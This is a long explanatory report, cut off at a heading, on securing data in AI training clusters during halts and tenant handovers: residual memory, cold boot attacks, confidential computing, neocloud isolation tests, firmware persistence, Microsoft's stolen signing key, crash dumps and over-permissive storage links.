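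Slurm runs the epilog script when a job ends and releases its nodes. If an operator pauses a job but leaves it in place, as OpenAI's Control Room appears to do, the job has not ended and the epilog does not run. The batch, weights and gradients can then stay in accelerator memory for as long as the pause lasts. Investigators may want the data kept there, but the operator should choose this deliberately.

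The epilog also cannot run if the node crashes, since the program that starts it crashes too. Mittal and colleagues describe a proposal for a helper process that would erase GPU memory as soon as the main program died unexpectedly, but a node crash would stop the helper as well. If the node then restarts without losing power, Maurice's results suggest that the accelerators could still hold old data, at least with error correction off. The simplest remedy is to clear them before the next job, using a script called a prolog that Slurm can run at that point. If the prolog fails, Slurm takes the node out of service.

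A GPU reset does not clear main memory, so the epilog would also have to empty the page cache, which held up to 1 TB per node at Zyphra. Dropping the cache in Linux only marks the pages as free. Their contents stay in the memory chips until the system reuses the pages, unless an administrator has configured Linux to wipe pages when it frees them. Other programs cannot read the leftover data, but someone who obtains the memory modules might.

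### Main memory after a power cut

If the power fails, no script runs, and protection depends on how quickly the data in memory fades. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to refresh it many times a second. Without power the refreshing stops, but the charge takes some time to drain.

J. Alex Halderman and colleagues showed in *Lest We Remember* (2008) that memory holds data after a power cut for longer than most people had assumed. At room temperature, the memory in their test computers kept much of its contents for seconds. Chilled memory lasted for minutes with few errors, which gave them time to move it to another machine and copy the data. They called this a cold boot attack. The computers used memory several generations older than a current server's, so the exact decay times should not be applied to a modern cluster.

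The researchers mainly wanted to recover disk encryption keys. A key is useless if even one bit is wrong, and errors are likely after a power cut. A 64-byte data key like those in the running example has 512 bits. If 1% of bits have changed, about five of the key's bits would be wrong on average, and the chance that all are right would be about 0.6% (0.99^512).

The cipher AES works in rounds, each with its own round key, and encryption software usually calculates these keys in advance and keeps them in memory. A 32-byte AES key expands to 240 bytes. Each part follows from the others by a fixed rule, so an error that appears as memory fades conflicts with correct bits elsewhere. Halderman and colleagues used these conflicts to find and correct the errors. They also used the fact that bits in any one region of memory mostly fade towards the same value, so a bit that still has the opposite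 value is almost certainly right. They recovered the keys of several popular disk encryption products.

In the running example, a thief who reached one node quickly enough could unlock its 30 TB disk. The other 127 disks have different keys, but if the dataset is smaller than 30 TB, one disk may hold all of it.

The training text in the page cache doesn't need such careful repair. If each token is 32 bits long and 1% of bits were wrong, about 72% of the tokens would still be intact (0.99^32), enough to understand most letters and probably to identify many of the patients.

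The cheapest defence is to have guards keep everyone away from the nodes for several minutes after a power-off, by which time the data in unchilled memory should have faded. This doesn't work if an intruder is already in the room, or if the apparent power-off is only a restart, in which case the memory may never lose power. A crash can also write part of memory to disk as a crash file, which waiting won't remove.

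Memory encryption is a stronger defence. Some server processors can encrypt everything they write to main memory with a temporary key that stays inside the processor, so a thief who chills and removes the modules gets only scrambled data, including a scrambled copy of the disk key.

### Memory packaged with the accelerator

No published experiment appears to have tried a cold boot attack on the memory packaged with a modern accelerator. The closest evidence is Maurice's hard reboot test, in which no data survived. The researchers used older cards at ordinary temperatures and searched the memory only after a normal restart, which gave the charge more time to drain than a prepared thief would allow.

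Accelerator memory also stores bits as charges that leak away, so there is no physical reason to think its contents can't be recovered after a power cut. Recovering them would be much harder, though, because the memory sits in stacks inside the same package as the processor, and a thief cannot unplug it and move it to another machine. They would have to restore power to the accelerator and read the memory before the driver scrubbed it. Accelerators also run hot, and heat makes the charge drain faster. Main memory is therefore the more attractive target after a power cut, and it also holds the disk keys.

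### Protecting data while the machine is running

Unlike clearing scripts and waiting periods, confidential computing does not depend on the operator being honest. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines how it works on NVIDIA's H100.

The customer's software runs in a virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's main memory with a temporary key. During startup, the virtual machine and the accelerator establish session keys and use them to encrypt the data that passes between them, because the host could intercept it. Before it sends any of the customer's data, the virtual machine requests attestation, a signed report proving that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. The signature depends on a secret that NVIDIA builds into each chip during manufacture.

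The H100 accelerator has to decrypt data to calculate with it, so it keeps the data unencrypted in a protected region of its memory and relies on a hardware firewall to keep the host out. Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading the accelerator's control registers from the host. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA has not fully documented their purpose.

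This design should work well in a shutdown. NVIDIA's patents describe a security processor on the chip that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory during a reset, before the host can see that memory again. This clearing is built into the accelerator, so it does not depend on the operator's script. However, Gu and colleagues could not inspect the firmware that does the clearing because NVIDIA keeps it closed. They also found that some signals involved in scrubbing memory travel without protection, which might let a hostile host interfere, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA. Wang and Oswald (2024) argue more broadly in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that such systems require trust in the manufacturer and are hard to verify rigorously.

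Whoever controls the host can still cut off the virtual machine at any time. The protection makes an investigation harder, because any evidence that existed only in memory is lost when the session keys and the temporary memory key disappear. Gu and colleagues' server had eight H100s, but its setup supported confidential computing on only one at a time, a practical limit for training. Newer versions support several accelerators, which a cluster like the running example would need.

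### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, several research teams broke the protection of main memory by attacking the hardware. In one attack, TEE.fail, researchers placed a device between a server's memory modules and its motherboard and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The same data written to the same address always produced the same encrypted result, so the researchers could use repeats to work out secrets, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation. On AMD processors, they recovered keys from software running in the protected virtual machine, but not the processor's own attestation keys.

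Someone with an Intel attestation key can forge the report customers use to check that their data is protected. This affects accelerators too, because NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. TEE.fail showed that a dishonest operator could convince a customer that an AI job was protected when it was not. The attack did not require reading the memory inside the accelerator's package. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's security model excludes attacks that open the package to probe that memory, because such attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

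The 2025 attacks require physical access and a running machine, so they cannot recover data from a cluster that is already off. But a power-off is the best time for someone to open a server and fit the device these attacks use, which would start working when the cluster restarts. Attestation may not reveal the device, because the processor and its firmware are still genuine. If the machines were left unwatched while off, the operator should inspect them before releasing any keys.

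## Rented AI clusters: a 2026 test of 25 providers

A company that owns its cluster can guard the machines after a power-off and inspect them before a restart, but one that rents can no longer monitor them after handing them back and has to trust the provider to clear them before the next tenant arrives. Many AI developers rent from neoclouds, which are cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs.

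*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the research firm SemiAnalysis's tests of how well neoclouds keep their tenants apart. The tests ran from April to July 2026 and covered 32 clusters from 25 providers. The testers mostly worked with an ordinary customer's access. They checked for publicly known software flaws, some more than three years old, and for mistakes in how each provider had set up its systems. Known flaws and setup mistakes were enough for the tests, which uncovered no new flaws.

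### What one tenant could see of another

At some providers, the testers could list other tenants' machines or watch their activity on a monitoring dashboard. At several, a flaw that NVIDIA had already fixed in its container software let them break out of a container and gain root (full administrator) access to the virtual machine around it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine.

In the most serious case, a provider put several tenants on the same nodes under one installation of Kubernetes, software that assigns containers to machines. All the software on the cluster was at least two years out of date, and the program that controls each node had a public internet address. The provider gave the testers a second account, and they showed that one account could run commands inside the other. One of the real tenants sold the public access to AI models, so an attacker could have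 read its customers' prompts and perhaps altered the replies.

The exposed tenants included banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the world's ten largest economies. The testers describe seeing mostly operational information, such as GPU use, project names and how full each directory was. They do not report opening anyone's training data.

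SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found and gave each one 90 days to fix it. When a provider was slow or hostile, the firm informed the provider's customers and investors. No deadline expired, though the firm sometimes accepted written confirmation of a repair without checking it. The provider that had exposed the intelligence agency fixed the problem within a week, while the one with the shared nodes took a few months.

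Nanos and colleagues do not name the providers with the serious faults or say how many had each one, so a customer can't use the results to estimate the risk at a particular neocloud. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells research on this market. About three weeks later, it published its ratings of 77 providers. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) say in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that the security article had "teased" these ratings. The providers supplied the clusters for testing, and one blamed a missing security key on the rush to get the machines ready, so a paying customer's cluster might be better configured. But a provider hoping for a good rating also has a reason to fix faults before handing over a test cluster.

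vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) corroborates one case. vCluster makes the software that the provider with the shared nodes used to separate its tenants. The company accepts the findings but says the provider set up the product against its instructions, which tell anyone serving outside customers to give each tenant its own nodes. It designed the shared arrangement for departments within one company. vCluster sells the tools it recommends, but SemiAnalysis also blamed the provider's configuration. vCluster says it helped the provider move to a safer design before the article appeared.

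### Machines passed on without rebuilding

The most important finding for a departing customer is that some providers do not rebuild machines between tenants. Rebuilding means erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system and firmware. Nanos and colleagues list the lack of automatic tools for this as a common design fault, and they saw machines pass between tenants without being rebuilt at the provider with the shared nodes. According to vCluster, only policies such as scheduling rules separated the tenants' machines there, so a node could move from one tenant to another with its old installation intact.

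Suppose the customer training on hospital letters leaves such a provider. After the job ends, the cached letters may stay on the node's local disk, along with scripts, logs and access tokens. The next tenant works inside a container and normally can't see them. But if the container software has the flaw that the testers exploited, and no virtual machine separates the tenant from the node, that tenant can become root on the node and read whatever is left. Disk encryption doesn't help while the node is running. Nanos and colleagues report both faults but no theft of leftover files, so I infer this risk from the two together.

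### What a provider's keys still open

On one cluster, the provider's key gave root access to every node without a password. If the cluster in the running example had such a key, anyone holding it could log in to all 128 nodes after a halt and read the 3.8 PB on their unlocked disks, the page caches and any storage still mounted. Revoking access for the customer's staff would not prevent this.

The login key is useless while the nodes are powered off, but it works again when they restart. The customer should remove it from the nodes before their disks unlock, or have the key management service withhold the data keys until someone has checked. Once the customer leaves for good, the provider controls the machines and hardly needs a login key, so the customer's protection depends on having left no readable data on them.

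At another provider, each tenant's monitoring dashboard showed only its own machines, but the token behind the testers' dashboard could fetch every tenant's logs and measurements. Nanos and colleagues also criticise arrangements that let a provider's employees open tenants' logs and dashboards without permission.

Stopping a cluster does not remove these records, because the provider stores them on its own monitoring system. A competitor with that token could have seen GPU use on a tenant's nodes fall to zero and inferred that training had stopped. It could then have kept reading the history until the provider deleted it or replaced the token. Directory names alone might reveal which hospital had supplied the letters, and the competitor could also have read any letter text that had ended up in the collected logs. The departed customer can't revoke this token and probably doesn't know it exists.

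### The computer on the network card

Many AI servers connect to the network through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with a small computer on it. NVIDIA's BlueField cards have their own processor cores, memory and copy of Linux. Providers use them to run firewalls and keep tenants' networks apart. The card stores this software itself, so erasing the server's disk and reinstalling its operating system does not change what is on the card.

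NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* explains that a BlueField DPU trusts the server by default, and that the server's administrator can update the DPU's firmware and change its settings. This is reasonable when one company runs both the server and the DPU. But a customer who rents a whole server is usually its administrator, and Nanos and colleagues point out that such a customer could install an entirely new system on the DPU. NVIDIA's zero-trust mode can block this, but someone has to turn it on. The testers had checked only a handful of providers for this weakness and found at least one server where a customer could do this. Some BlueField-3 DPUs ship with their processor cores inactive and work as ordinary network cards, so a customer has to ask about the mode as well as the model.

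A tampered card mainly threatens the next tenant, whose traffic passes through it. The departing customer's letters are mostly on disks and in memory. But a customer who gives up its nodes during a long pause and later rents them again faces the same threat from anyone who used them in between.

*The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) showed that altered firmware can survive a real handover. Researchers at Eclypsium, a firmware security company, rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud. They changed one bit of a text comment in the management controller's firmware, added an administrator account to the controller, and returned the server. Then they rented more servers using a different account until they got the same machine back, which they identified by its serial number.

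IBM's clean-up had removed the extra account but not the altered firmware. The controller's root password had not changed, and it still held logs from the earlier rental, so a new tenant could learn some of what the previous one had done. IBM rated the problem as low severity. Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10, because the controller can read the server's memory and files and send data out over the network. The higher score seems more accurate, although the researchers' own change was harmless. IBM announced countermeasures the day before Eclypsium published.

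Providers may have improved since then, but controllers still have this kind of weakness. Supermicro made the rented server. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Binarly got around Supermicro's fix for a flaw that let malicious firmware pass its checks. SecurityWeek reported that a malicious update could give an attacker lasting control of both the controller and the operating system.

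### Handing back one node

NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes how the company's Infra Controller tool prepares a server for its next tenant. The procedure covers most of what a clean handover needs for a single node in the running example, but leaves a few gaps for the customer and provider to fill.

Before the tool starts, the customer should copy any checkpoints and evidence it wants to keep, revoke the access tokens its jobs used, and block the wrapping key for the node's disk. Blocking the key matters because the tool first restarts the node with the provider's own software and erases the disk only later. In between, that software runs on a machine holding up to 30 TB of hospital letters. If only the customer's key service can unlock the disk, the provider's software cannot read them.

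The tool then takes the node off the tenant's network. According to NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, the tool doesn't report the release as complete until the network card confirms the move. Training clusters often have a second network, InfiniBand, which uses partition keys to control which machines can see each other. In the SemiAnalysis tests, one provider had created a separate partition for its tenant but left the default one active, so the testers could see 532 machine names and connection points, including other customers'. On another cluster, they could see 80 nodes, but their own four couldn't reach each other. The provider therefore has to remove a released node from every partition its tenant used, including any default one, and should scan the network from the node to confirm the removal.

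The tool then erases the disk. Overwriting 30 TB at 5 GB per second would take 100 minutes, so the tool uses the drive's built-in cryptographic erase, which can finish much sooner. If the erase fails, the tool keeps the node out of service.

Under NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a set of requirements for AI clouds, providers must wipe GPU memory between tenants, but the tool's list of clean-up results has no entry for this. The provider should reset the eight accelerators, which hold 640 GB in total, and record the reset. For main memory, the tool checks only that the node is set to request a firmware overwrite at restart, not that the overwrite happens. Providers can add a full power drain if their own rules require it.

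The next step is to check the firmware on the server, the management controller and the network card. The tool compares the installed versions with the provider's standard ones. A version check alone would probably have missed Eclypsium's change, which altered a comment, so reinstalling the firmware on all three is safer. The tool can also verify measurements that the server records at startup, but this is off by default. The provider should also reset the server's startup settings and its security chip, which can store keys.

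The management controller also needs a new password and a cleared log, once investigators have copied anything they need. According to NVIDIA's *Overview* of the tool, the tool blocks tenants from reaching the controller during the rental, which makes tampering much harder.

These steps don't affect the logs and backups that the provider keeps elsewhere. Infra Controller, for example, sends everything a server prints on its console to a central log system. NVIDIA also requires providers to keep audit logs for at least 30 days, and an investigator may well need them for longer. The customer should agree deletion dates for logs, snapshots and backups in the contract, and should itself delete the tokenised letters from shared storage. It should also ask for the clean-up results for all 128 nodes, listed by serial number, because one unerased disk could hold every letter.

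### Why large developers rent whole machines

According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI companies rent whole servers, known as bare metal, and generally limit the provider to read-only access. Because no other customer shares the server, one who breaks out of a container doesn't reach a machine that holds the company's data. The company can also install its own operating system, leave out the provider's login key and decide which service releases the disk keys.

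A customer renting this way has to patch the servers and may have to erase them itself, since staff with read-only access can't. The customer also depends more on the provider having locked down the network cards and management controllers, because every earlier tenant probably had administrator access too.

Read-only access mainly prevents tampering. A provider's employee who can read a dataset can usually copy it, so the customer also has to limit which systems employees can access. The provider still has physical control and can restart a node with different software or remove its disks, so the customer should keep the wrapping keys in its own key service.

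## Microsoft's stolen signing key

A customer that keeps the wrapping keys in its own key service also has to make sure that no copy ends up somewhere less secure. In 2023, intruders read the email of government departments and other organisations for weeks using a stolen key that Microsoft had created to sign logins. Microsoft at first blamed the theft on a crash dump, a copy of memory that a computer saves when a program fails. Training clusters also produce crash dumps, so the breach is relevant here even though it involved neither an AI cluster nor a shutdown.

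### How one key opened other organisations' mail

When someone logs in to an online service, an identity system checks their password and gives their browser an access token signed with a private signing key. A mail server that receives the token checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. If the signature is valid, the server releases the mail without asking for a password. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) explains that anyone who obtains the private key can forge tokens that the server will accept.

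Encryption at rest doesn't protect mail from a thief who has a signing key. The key can't decrypt the mail, but the thief can use it to forge a login token. The mail server accepts the token as real and decrypts the mail as usual.

The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and enterprise accounts in one shared list. Its code library checked that a signature was genuine but not that the key was valid for that type of account. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the developers of the mail system wrongly assumed that the library checked both. After they switched to the shared list in 2022, a token signed with a consumer key could open enterprise mail.

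The thieves could then have entered almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, but they were selective. Microsoft named the group Storm-0558 and linked it to China. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

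The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023. Microsoft had not noticed the forged tokens, but the department paid extra for a log of access to individual mailboxes, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual entries.

A training cluster usually has a similar login system, with its own key for signing the tokens that give access to object storage. If that key has leaked, revoking every job's token after a halt achieves little, because the thief can make new ones. The Board recommends that cloud providers record each token they issue and reject any token missing from the record, which would block a forged token even if it had a valid signature.

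### What a crash dump contains

Engineers use a crash dump, also called a core dump, to find out why a program failed. If the operating system fails, the dump can cover much of the machine's memory. A dump may include the data the program was working on, as well as keys and passwords that its developers never meant to store on disk.

A power cut doesn't produce a dump, because no software is left running to write one, but other abrupt shutdowns can produce many. An operator may make a frozen job dump its memory before stopping it, to find out later why it froze. One node's failure can also make the programs on other nodes abort, because they time out waiting for its share of the gradients. On Linux, an abort produces a core dump if the system's settings allow it. If each accelerator in the running example has its own program, switching off one node during a run could leave up to 1,016 dumps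 on the other 127 nodes.

Lee's *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* describes a 2025 leak from TeleMessage, a company that archives chat messages. Anyone who opened a certain web address could download a copy of the archive server's memory, which included chat logs in plain text. A diagnostic feature created this memory dump on request, so the server didn't need to crash. DDoSecrets, a group that publishes leaked data, released 410 GB of these dumps.

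### The first explanation and its correction

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft gave a detailed account of how it had probably lost the key. It published a correction on March 12, 2024.

| September 2023 account | March 2024 correction |
|---|---|
| A crash of the consumer signing system in April 2021 left a dump that contained the key | Microsoft has not found a dump containing the key |
| A timing error let the key into the dump | The timing error affected only whether the dump could leave the secure signing environment |
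| Staff moved the dump to a debugging network connected to the internet, following standard practice | Microsoft's rules did not forbid such a move at the time, so it could have happened |
| Storm-0558 probably took the dump through an engineer's account | Still the leading hypothesis for how the key got out, but without a known dump |

Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the group used the account of an engineer from a company that Microsoft had recently bought, and that it looked for documents about identity systems. However, Microsoft had no direct evidence connecting that intrusion with the stolen key, and it no longer had logs that could have shown the theft.

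Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider when the key was created and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In November 2023, it told the Board it had realised soon after publishing its account that the account was inaccurate, but it didn't correct it publicly for another four months. According to the Board, Microsoft had come to consider a crash dump no more likely than the other explanations. The correction gives a different impression, because its leading hypothesis is still that key material left the signing environment and reached a debugging network.

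At a congressional hearing in June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the delay by relaying his team's view that the change in the hypothesis would not have given anyone "useful or actionable information", according to TechTarget's *Congress grills Microsoft president over security failures*. The Board disagreed, and its argument is stronger. A company that doesn't know how it lost a key can't be sure that it has fixed the weakness, and a customer who believed the first account might have tightened only its handling of crash dumps.

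Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still refers to the methods the company "suspects" the group used. The case is good evidence of what a stolen signing key can do, but this uncertainty makes it weak evidence that crash dumps leak keys. TeleMessage is a better example of such a leak.

### A key that outlived its retirement date

The key's age is much better documented than its theft. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed this because it had trouble strengthening the consumer key system. The enterprise system already replaced its keys regularly and automatically, while staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After a major cloud outage in 2021 linked to manual replacement, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. The responsible teams received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys.

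The planned retirement date fell before both the crash in Microsoft's first explanation and the break-in through the engineer's account. If Microsoft's services had stopped accepting the key on schedule, it would have been useless to the thieves even if they had stolen it the way Microsoft first described. The same is true of most other ways they might have obtained it, except those that would have let them take the replacement just as easily, such as a quantum computer or lasting access to the signing system.

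Rotating a signing key means issuing a new key and making every server that checks tokens reject the old one, which remains dangerous until they all do. Microsoft described the stolen key as "inactive", and its own systems were no longer supposed to sign tokens with it, but the servers that checked tokens still accepted its signatures.

According to Microsoft's timeline, the company blocked tokens signed with the stolen key in its web mail service on June 27, finished replacing the key on June 29, and blocked the remaining tokens for affected consumer accounts on July 3. It also had to clear stored copies of the login data from other systems. An operator who revokes a signing key during a halt should therefore test an old token against each service, because some may have cached the earlier approval.

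The revoked key then helped investigators detect intruders. Microsoft's own systems no longer needed it, so every new attempt to sign with it came from an intruder. A cluster operator can detect intruders the same way by logging requests made with retired keys and expired tokens.

The Board suggests rotating keys automatically and often, for example every month. This matters for a shutdown because operators often freeze changes to their systems after an outage or an emergency halt. A freeze that includes key rotation may last much longer than the emergency, as it did at Microsoft. The operator should set an end date for the freeze and keep a separate alarm for old keys. Some keys may also expire during a long shutdown, so staff need a way to renew them before restarting.

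Rotation is less effective for keys that encrypt stored data. If an operator replaces the wrapping key for a node's disk, the data key it encrypts usually stays the same. A thief who has found the 64-byte data key in a crash dump can still read the disk until the operator re-encrypts all 30 TB with a new data key.

### What dumps on a training cluster can contain

NVIDIA accelerators can write their own core dumps. *GPU Core Dump Support*, from the makers of the TotalView debugger, notes that this feature is off by default. When it is on, the dump includes GPU memory unless someone changes another setting, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. In the running example, one accelerator's dump could be as large as 80 GB. With batches the size of Lablup's, the dump could contain as much text from hospital letters as a novel, along with weights and gradients.

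The dump's default file name contains the node's name and the program's process number but no folder, so the dump normally goes into the job's working directory, which is often on the shared file system. The dump puts data on disk that would have faded from memory after a power-off. Other members of the project may be able to open the file, and a backup program may copy it.

| File | Possible contents | Likely destination |
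|---|---|---|
| Accelerator core dump | Current batch, weights and gradients | Job's working directory |
| Core dump of the training program | Letters waiting to be processed, access tokens | Local disk or shared file system |
| Crash dump of the operating system | The disk's data key, perhaps cached letters | Local disk or a central dump server |
| Snapshot of a virtual machine | All its main memory, including keys | Storage run by the provider |
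| Debugging log | A letter that caused an error, access tokens | Central log system |

An engineer may copy the file from any of these places to a laptop or send it to a manufacturer's support team. These copies are easy to lose track of, like the forgotten storage links that have exposed other companies' data.

The operating system's crash dump needs the most care. Linux can leave cached files and ordinary programs' memory out of it, but engineers need the memory of the kernel, the system's core, to diagnose the crash, and that memory contains the disk's data key. A thief with this dump and the matching disk could read everything on the disk. If an operator later tries to erase the disk by destroying its keys, they must also destroy the copy in the dump.

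Some snapshots are much less sensitive. PyTorch, a software library for training models, can record how a job uses accelerator memory. This record lists the size of each block and the code that requested it, but not the data inside.

### Finding the fault without keeping the data

Engineers can diagnose many accelerator faults without seeing the data. vLLM's *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), a guide from the developers of open-source software for running language models, recommends settings that leave the accelerator's global, shared, local and constant memory out of the dump. The dump still records where each part of the program was when it failed. The registers may still contain a few data values, but far fewer than a batch does.

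The same settings work for a job that has frozen. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* describes how a user can trigger the dump by hand through a named pipe, a special file that passes a request to the running program. A halt script can do the same just before it stops the job. Only that script and a few engineers should have permission to write to the pipe.

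If a malformed letter caused the failure, a dump without data won't show which one. The training program can log the letter's identification number but not its text. An engineer with permission to read the letters can then look up the letter in object storage, which records the access.

Sometimes engineers do need the memory contents, for instance when a calculation fails only with certain numbers. A second person should approve a full dump, and the node should encrypt it before writing it to disk. The node can use a public key for this while the matching private key stays in a hardware security module outside the cluster, so someone who later breaks into the node can't decrypt the dump.

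Engineers should examine the full dump on a machine inside the protected environment. Microsoft now forbids staff to take such files out of its production systems. Automatic scanners can look for keys in a dump before anyone opens it, but Microsoft's investigation found limitations in its own. A scanner can easily miss a disk key, because it is a string of random-looking bytes, and tokenised letters, because they are numbers.

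vLLM also describes a setting that creates no file at all. When an error occurs, the accelerator stops with its memory intact and waits for an engineer to connect a debugger. This avoids leaving a dump behind, but, as with any paused job, the letters stay in memory until someone ends the job and clears the accelerator.

Confidential computing restricts debugging because it keeps outsiders from reading the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB* debugger manual lists support for debugging through a separate "devtools mode". A team that uses this mode should try to reproduce the fault with invented letters, since a debugger shows what a program is doing with its data.

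Microsoft has also reduced the chance that a dump contains a signing key. It moved its signing keys to hardware security modules with automatic rotation, and the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines. By November 2025, about 95% of the machines that sign enterprise logins had moved too, according to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. If a key never leaves its hardware module, a dump of the program that uses the key can't include it. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes similar hardware protection for keys used in AI workloads. But a training node that encrypts its disk in software still needs the data key in main memory, so its crash dumps remain sensitive.

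Full dumps should expire automatically. Two weeks is a reasonable starting point, except for files investigators have asked to keep. If each dump has its own data key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups.

Logs of who opened a dump or used a key should be kept much longer than the dump itself. Microsoft could not trace the theft partly because it no longer had the logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping access logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. These logs need only record the person, the time and the file, so keeping them doesn't preserve the dump's contents.

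After a crash, the operator should also replace any credentials that a full dump might contain, even if nobody appears to have copied the dump. Tokens that expire within an hour make this easier, because most will be useless before anyone opens the file.

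## Access that was never withdrawn: Microsoft, Oracle and Opexus

Tokens that expire within an hour protect data only if nobody also issues longer-lived ones. In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft posted a link on GitHub to some image-recognition models. The link also gave access to 38 TB of the company's private files, and it worked for almost three years. In 2025, an intruder stole login details from servers that Oracle called obsolete. The same year, according to prosecutors, a man who had just been fired by the US government contractor Opexus could still connect to its network and deleted about 96 databases.

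Only Microsoft's incident involved AI research, and none of these incidents involved shutting down a cluster. But a link, a server and an employee's login can all keep working after a cluster is shut down, because they don't depend on its nodes being on.

### Microsoft's 38 TB link

The GitHub page told readers to download the models from a web address in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In June 2023, a team at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the link opened the whole storage account, including backups of two employees' workstations. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

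Anyone with the link could also delete or overwrite files. The models were in a format that can run hidden code when a program opens the file, so an attacker could have planted code in a model to run on the computers of people who downloaded and opened it. Similarly, if training is halted, an intruder with such a link could alter a checkpoint during the pause, and the cluster would load it at the restart. To detect this, the operator can record a hash of each checkpoint (a short fingerprint calculated from the file) when the halt begins, and store it where the link doesn't give access.

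The researchers had set the link to expire on October 5, 2021. The day after it expired, someone changed the date to October 6, 2051. Neither company explains the change, but the timing suggests that the download had stopped working and someone wanted to prevent that from happening again. Under the first date, the exposure would have lasted less than 15 months instead of 35. The expiry date worked as intended, but one person could apparently extend it by 30 years without anyone checking what the link opened.

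Microsoft's regular scans of its own public code for exposed credentials had found this link, but the company wrongly treated the finding as a false alarm. Wiz reported the link on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled it within two days.

Microsoft (2023) gave a milder account of the damage. It wrote that the workstations had belonged to two former employees, that the link had exposed no customer data, and that no other internal services had been at risk. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the passwords Wiz found, unless they no longer worked, which Microsoft did not address. Wiz sells tools that find such links, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft agreed that the link was far too permissive.

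Neither company reported that anyone else had opened the private files. But Azure keeps its usage figures for only 93 days by default, less than a tenth of the time the link was public. Unless Microsoft had turned on fuller logging, it would have had little evidence of whether anyone opened the files in the first two and a half years.

### How a signed link works

Microsoft calls this kind of link a shared access signature, or SAS. Every storage account has a secret key. To create a link, a user chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. A program writes these choices into the web address and adds a signature for them, which can't be calculated without the key.

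When someone opens the link, the storage service recalculates the signature with its own copy of the key. If the two signatures match and the link hasn't expired, the service provides the file. If someone had only edited "2021" to "2051" in the address, the signatures would no longer match, so whoever extended Microsoft's link must have signed a new one.

Because the service can check a link this way without keeping a list of links, an administrator may be unable to find them. According to Wiz, the user's browser downloads the account key and signs the link itself, so Azure doesn't log the event or store anything. The account still looks private to an administrator who inspects it. If logging is turned on for the account, access logs can reveal the links that people use, but not an unused link in an old script. Wiz also cites a Microsoft report that intruders create such links to get back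 into accounts they have already broken into.

Microsoft wrote that an administrator can revoke a link at any time, but the side effects depend on the type of link. Microsoft's researchers used an account SAS, which can be cancelled only by replacing the account key. Replacing the key also cancels every other link signed with it. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* explains that a service SAS can instead refer to a stored access policy, a rule on the server that an administrator can change or withdraw. A user delegation SAS relies on its creator's identity and lasts at most seven days. Wiz advises companies not to use an account SAS to share files with outsiders.

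Others at Microsoft made the same mistake as the AI researchers. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes links that could have let attackers replace the installation files for PC Manager, a Microsoft program for Windows.

### Closing the links during a halt

Suppose the company training on hospital letters once gave a contractor an account SAS link valid for ten years. A halt doesn't cancel the link, just as it doesn't cancel a job's access token, and neither does closing the contractor's user account, because the link carries its own permission. Anyone who finds it in an old email can download the letters, even after the nodes have gone to a recycler.

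The operator can cancel the link by replacing the account key. People put this off on a busy cluster because it interrupts every job that relies on a link signed with the old key. Replacing the key during a halt is least disruptive because the jobs have already stopped. Investigators will need new links, and before the restart someone has to update any program that stores the key.

Short-lived links make this less urgent. Microsoft recommends that links expire within an hour and that programs request new ones as needed. If each of the 1,024 accelerators in the running example has its own program that renews its link every hour, the service that issues the links receives a request about every 3.5 seconds, which is a trivial load. Switching off that service then ends all access within an hour, and nobody has to track down the links. An hour is still long enough to copy several terabytes, so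 in an emergency the operator should also replace the account key.

None of this helps if any researcher can still fetch the account key and sign a link that lasts until 2051. Wiz suggests blocking the operation that retrieves the key, then replacing the key to cancel existing links. It also recommends keeping files meant for outsiders in a separate storage account. Had Microsoft done this, its link would have exposed only those files.

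### Oracle's obsolete servers

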